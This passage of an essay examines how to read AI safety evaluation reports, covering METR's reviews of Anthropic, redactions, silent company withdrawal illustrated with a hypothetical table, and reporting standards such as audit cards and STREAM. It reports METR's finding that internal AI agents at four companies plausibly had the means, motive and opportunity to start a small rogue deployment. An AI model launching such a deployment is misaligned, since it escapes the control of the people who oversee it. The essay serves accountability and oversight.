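A careful reader of the public version might have suspected that the speedup was large, though the clues were mixed. Benzinga reports that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into Anthropic's products and internal systems. Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well models could substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. But Model 2's combined benchmark score was only 1.5 points higher, which Zvi Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress. He also reports that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speedup at 1.5 or more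 in late September. Anyone who combined the two documents could have guessed a figure between 1.5 and 2, if both used the same measure.

The public waited about twelve weeks for the fuller account. If Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before, it made roughly as much progress in that time as it would previously have made in 24 weeks. Brinsa argues that such delays become more serious as models help to build their successors, because the delays use up the time available for oversight. Still, Anthropic had the right to redact METR's review and apparently left the private wording in, which a company determined to hide it would not have done.

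### Four companies and a silent way out

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. It assesses whether the AI agents working inside these companies between mid-February and mid-March could have started a rogue deployment. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it very hard to stop.

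METR opens its four-company report by saying that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. This assurance is weaker than the one it gave in October 2025, when it confirmed that Anthropic had marked every redaction. In the four-company report, METR noted a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to the risk, which it admits was a subjective judgement. It did not note the removal of some interesting details that supported its main claims.

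METR's work depends on good relationships with AI companies, and it says openly that this influenced both the project's design and smaller decisions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim because it was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

Leaving out poorly supported criticism is good practice if poorly supported praise is left out too. The lack of comparisons between companies is a bigger loss, because a regulator or customer would want to know whose agents posed the greatest danger. A reader commented under METR's summary that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". That was probably true in the spring, but by the autumn Anthropic and OpenAI were publicly promising to give evaluators access, which strengthened the evaluators' position.

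The companies could comment on a draft a week before publication but could not block it. However, any company could leave the project for any reason until it approved the use of its non-public information, and METR would not tell the public that it had left. Readers therefore can't know whether a fifth company took part and dropped out.

METR offered this silent exit partly to maintain its relationships. Without it, a first attempt with no established template might not have attracted anyone. The drawback is clearer with larger numbers.

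### An invented example of silent exit

In a hypothetical example, an assessor examines 100 companies, 40 of which have a serious problem. She finds the problem at 32 and misses it at eight. Half of the 32 then withdraw, and every other company lets her publish.

| | Companies assessed | Withdraw silently | Reports published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious problem, found | 32 | 16 | 16 |
| Serious problem, missed | 8 | 0 | 8 |
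| No serious problem | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Total | 100 | 16 | 84 |

Of the 84 published reports, 16 show a problem:

16 / 84 = 19%

But the assessor found a problem in 32% of her assessments, and 40% of the companies had one. Someone who treated the published reports as typical would think serious problems were less than half as common as they are, even if every report were accurate and unredacted.

In this example, the withdrawals don't make a favourable report less reliable. Of the 68 published reports that show no problem, eight (12%) are wrong, and that share would be the same if no company had withdrawn. Silent withdrawal mainly distorts the picture of the industry and spares the 16 companies public criticism. It can also affect the published reports, because a company that is free to withdraw has more power when it argues over a redaction.

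The assessor could repair much of the damage by publishing the number of assessments she started, without naming any companies. Readers would then know that 16 companies had left, and that the share of assessments that found a problem was between 16% (if she had found none at those companies) and 32% (if she had found one at each). In a group as small as METR's, though, people might easily guess who had left, so companies would have more reason to refuse to take part.

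### What to ask about any report

In 2025, Leon Staufer and colleagues suggested that auditors attach an "audit card" to their findings. It would state who the auditors are, what they examined, what methods they used, what access and resources they had, how they protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work. Most of the existing evaluation reports that Staufer and colleagues examined left out crucial context, such as the auditors' conflicts of interest or their level of access to the model.

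STREAM, the reporting standard that METR staff contributed to, covers the tests themselves. Tegan McCaslin and colleagues designed it for developers' published reports on dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. It asks developers to explain which threat a test represents, how they scored it, how hard they tried to bring out the model's abilities, and how the model compares with people. They should also state what result would have changed their conclusion, how much time staff had to interpret the results, and whether anyone disagreed.

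Under STREAM, the imaginary company that tested its model on questions about toxins would have to disclose its rushed schedule as well as its score. It should also report how uncertain the score is. Three usable answers out of 40 is a rate of 7.5%, but with so few questions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 20%. The company could truthfully say that its safeguards blocked more than 90% of harmful answers in the test, but the safeguards might block a smaller share in the product.

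A company could fill in both forms and still leave out a sentence expressing doubt, like the one in Anthropic's private report. The questions below therefore draw on the two proposals and on the problems that METR's reviews revealed.

- Which models does the report cover, and on what date? The company may have a stronger one by the time the report appears.
- What did the reviewer see apart from the report itself? A review without redactions may also be a review without much access.
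- Who could cut or block the text, and on what grounds? Does the report mark every cut, or only those the reviewer considered important?
- Which conclusions depend on the missing evidence? They deserve less confidence than conclusions a reader can check, even if the same reviewer endorses both.
- Does the reviewer accept the company's argument, or only its conclusion?
- Did the evidence exist when the company made its decision, or did it arrive later?
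- If a company says that a figure is below a limit, how far below is it, and how sure is the company?
- How long and how hard did the testers try, and what result would have made the company act differently?
- How does the report count missing answers, failed tests and abandoned studies?
- Who paid for the review, and what could the reviewer lose by criticising the company?
- How many companies began the assessment, and how many of them appear in the final report?
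- Is there enough evidence for a reader to disagree with the reviewer? Cotra thinks the report on the Hugging Face attack meets this test, and that anyone who reads it carefully can interpret it about as well as she can. If a report offers only a verdict, it amounts to expert testimony, and the reader has to judge it by the expert's record and independence.
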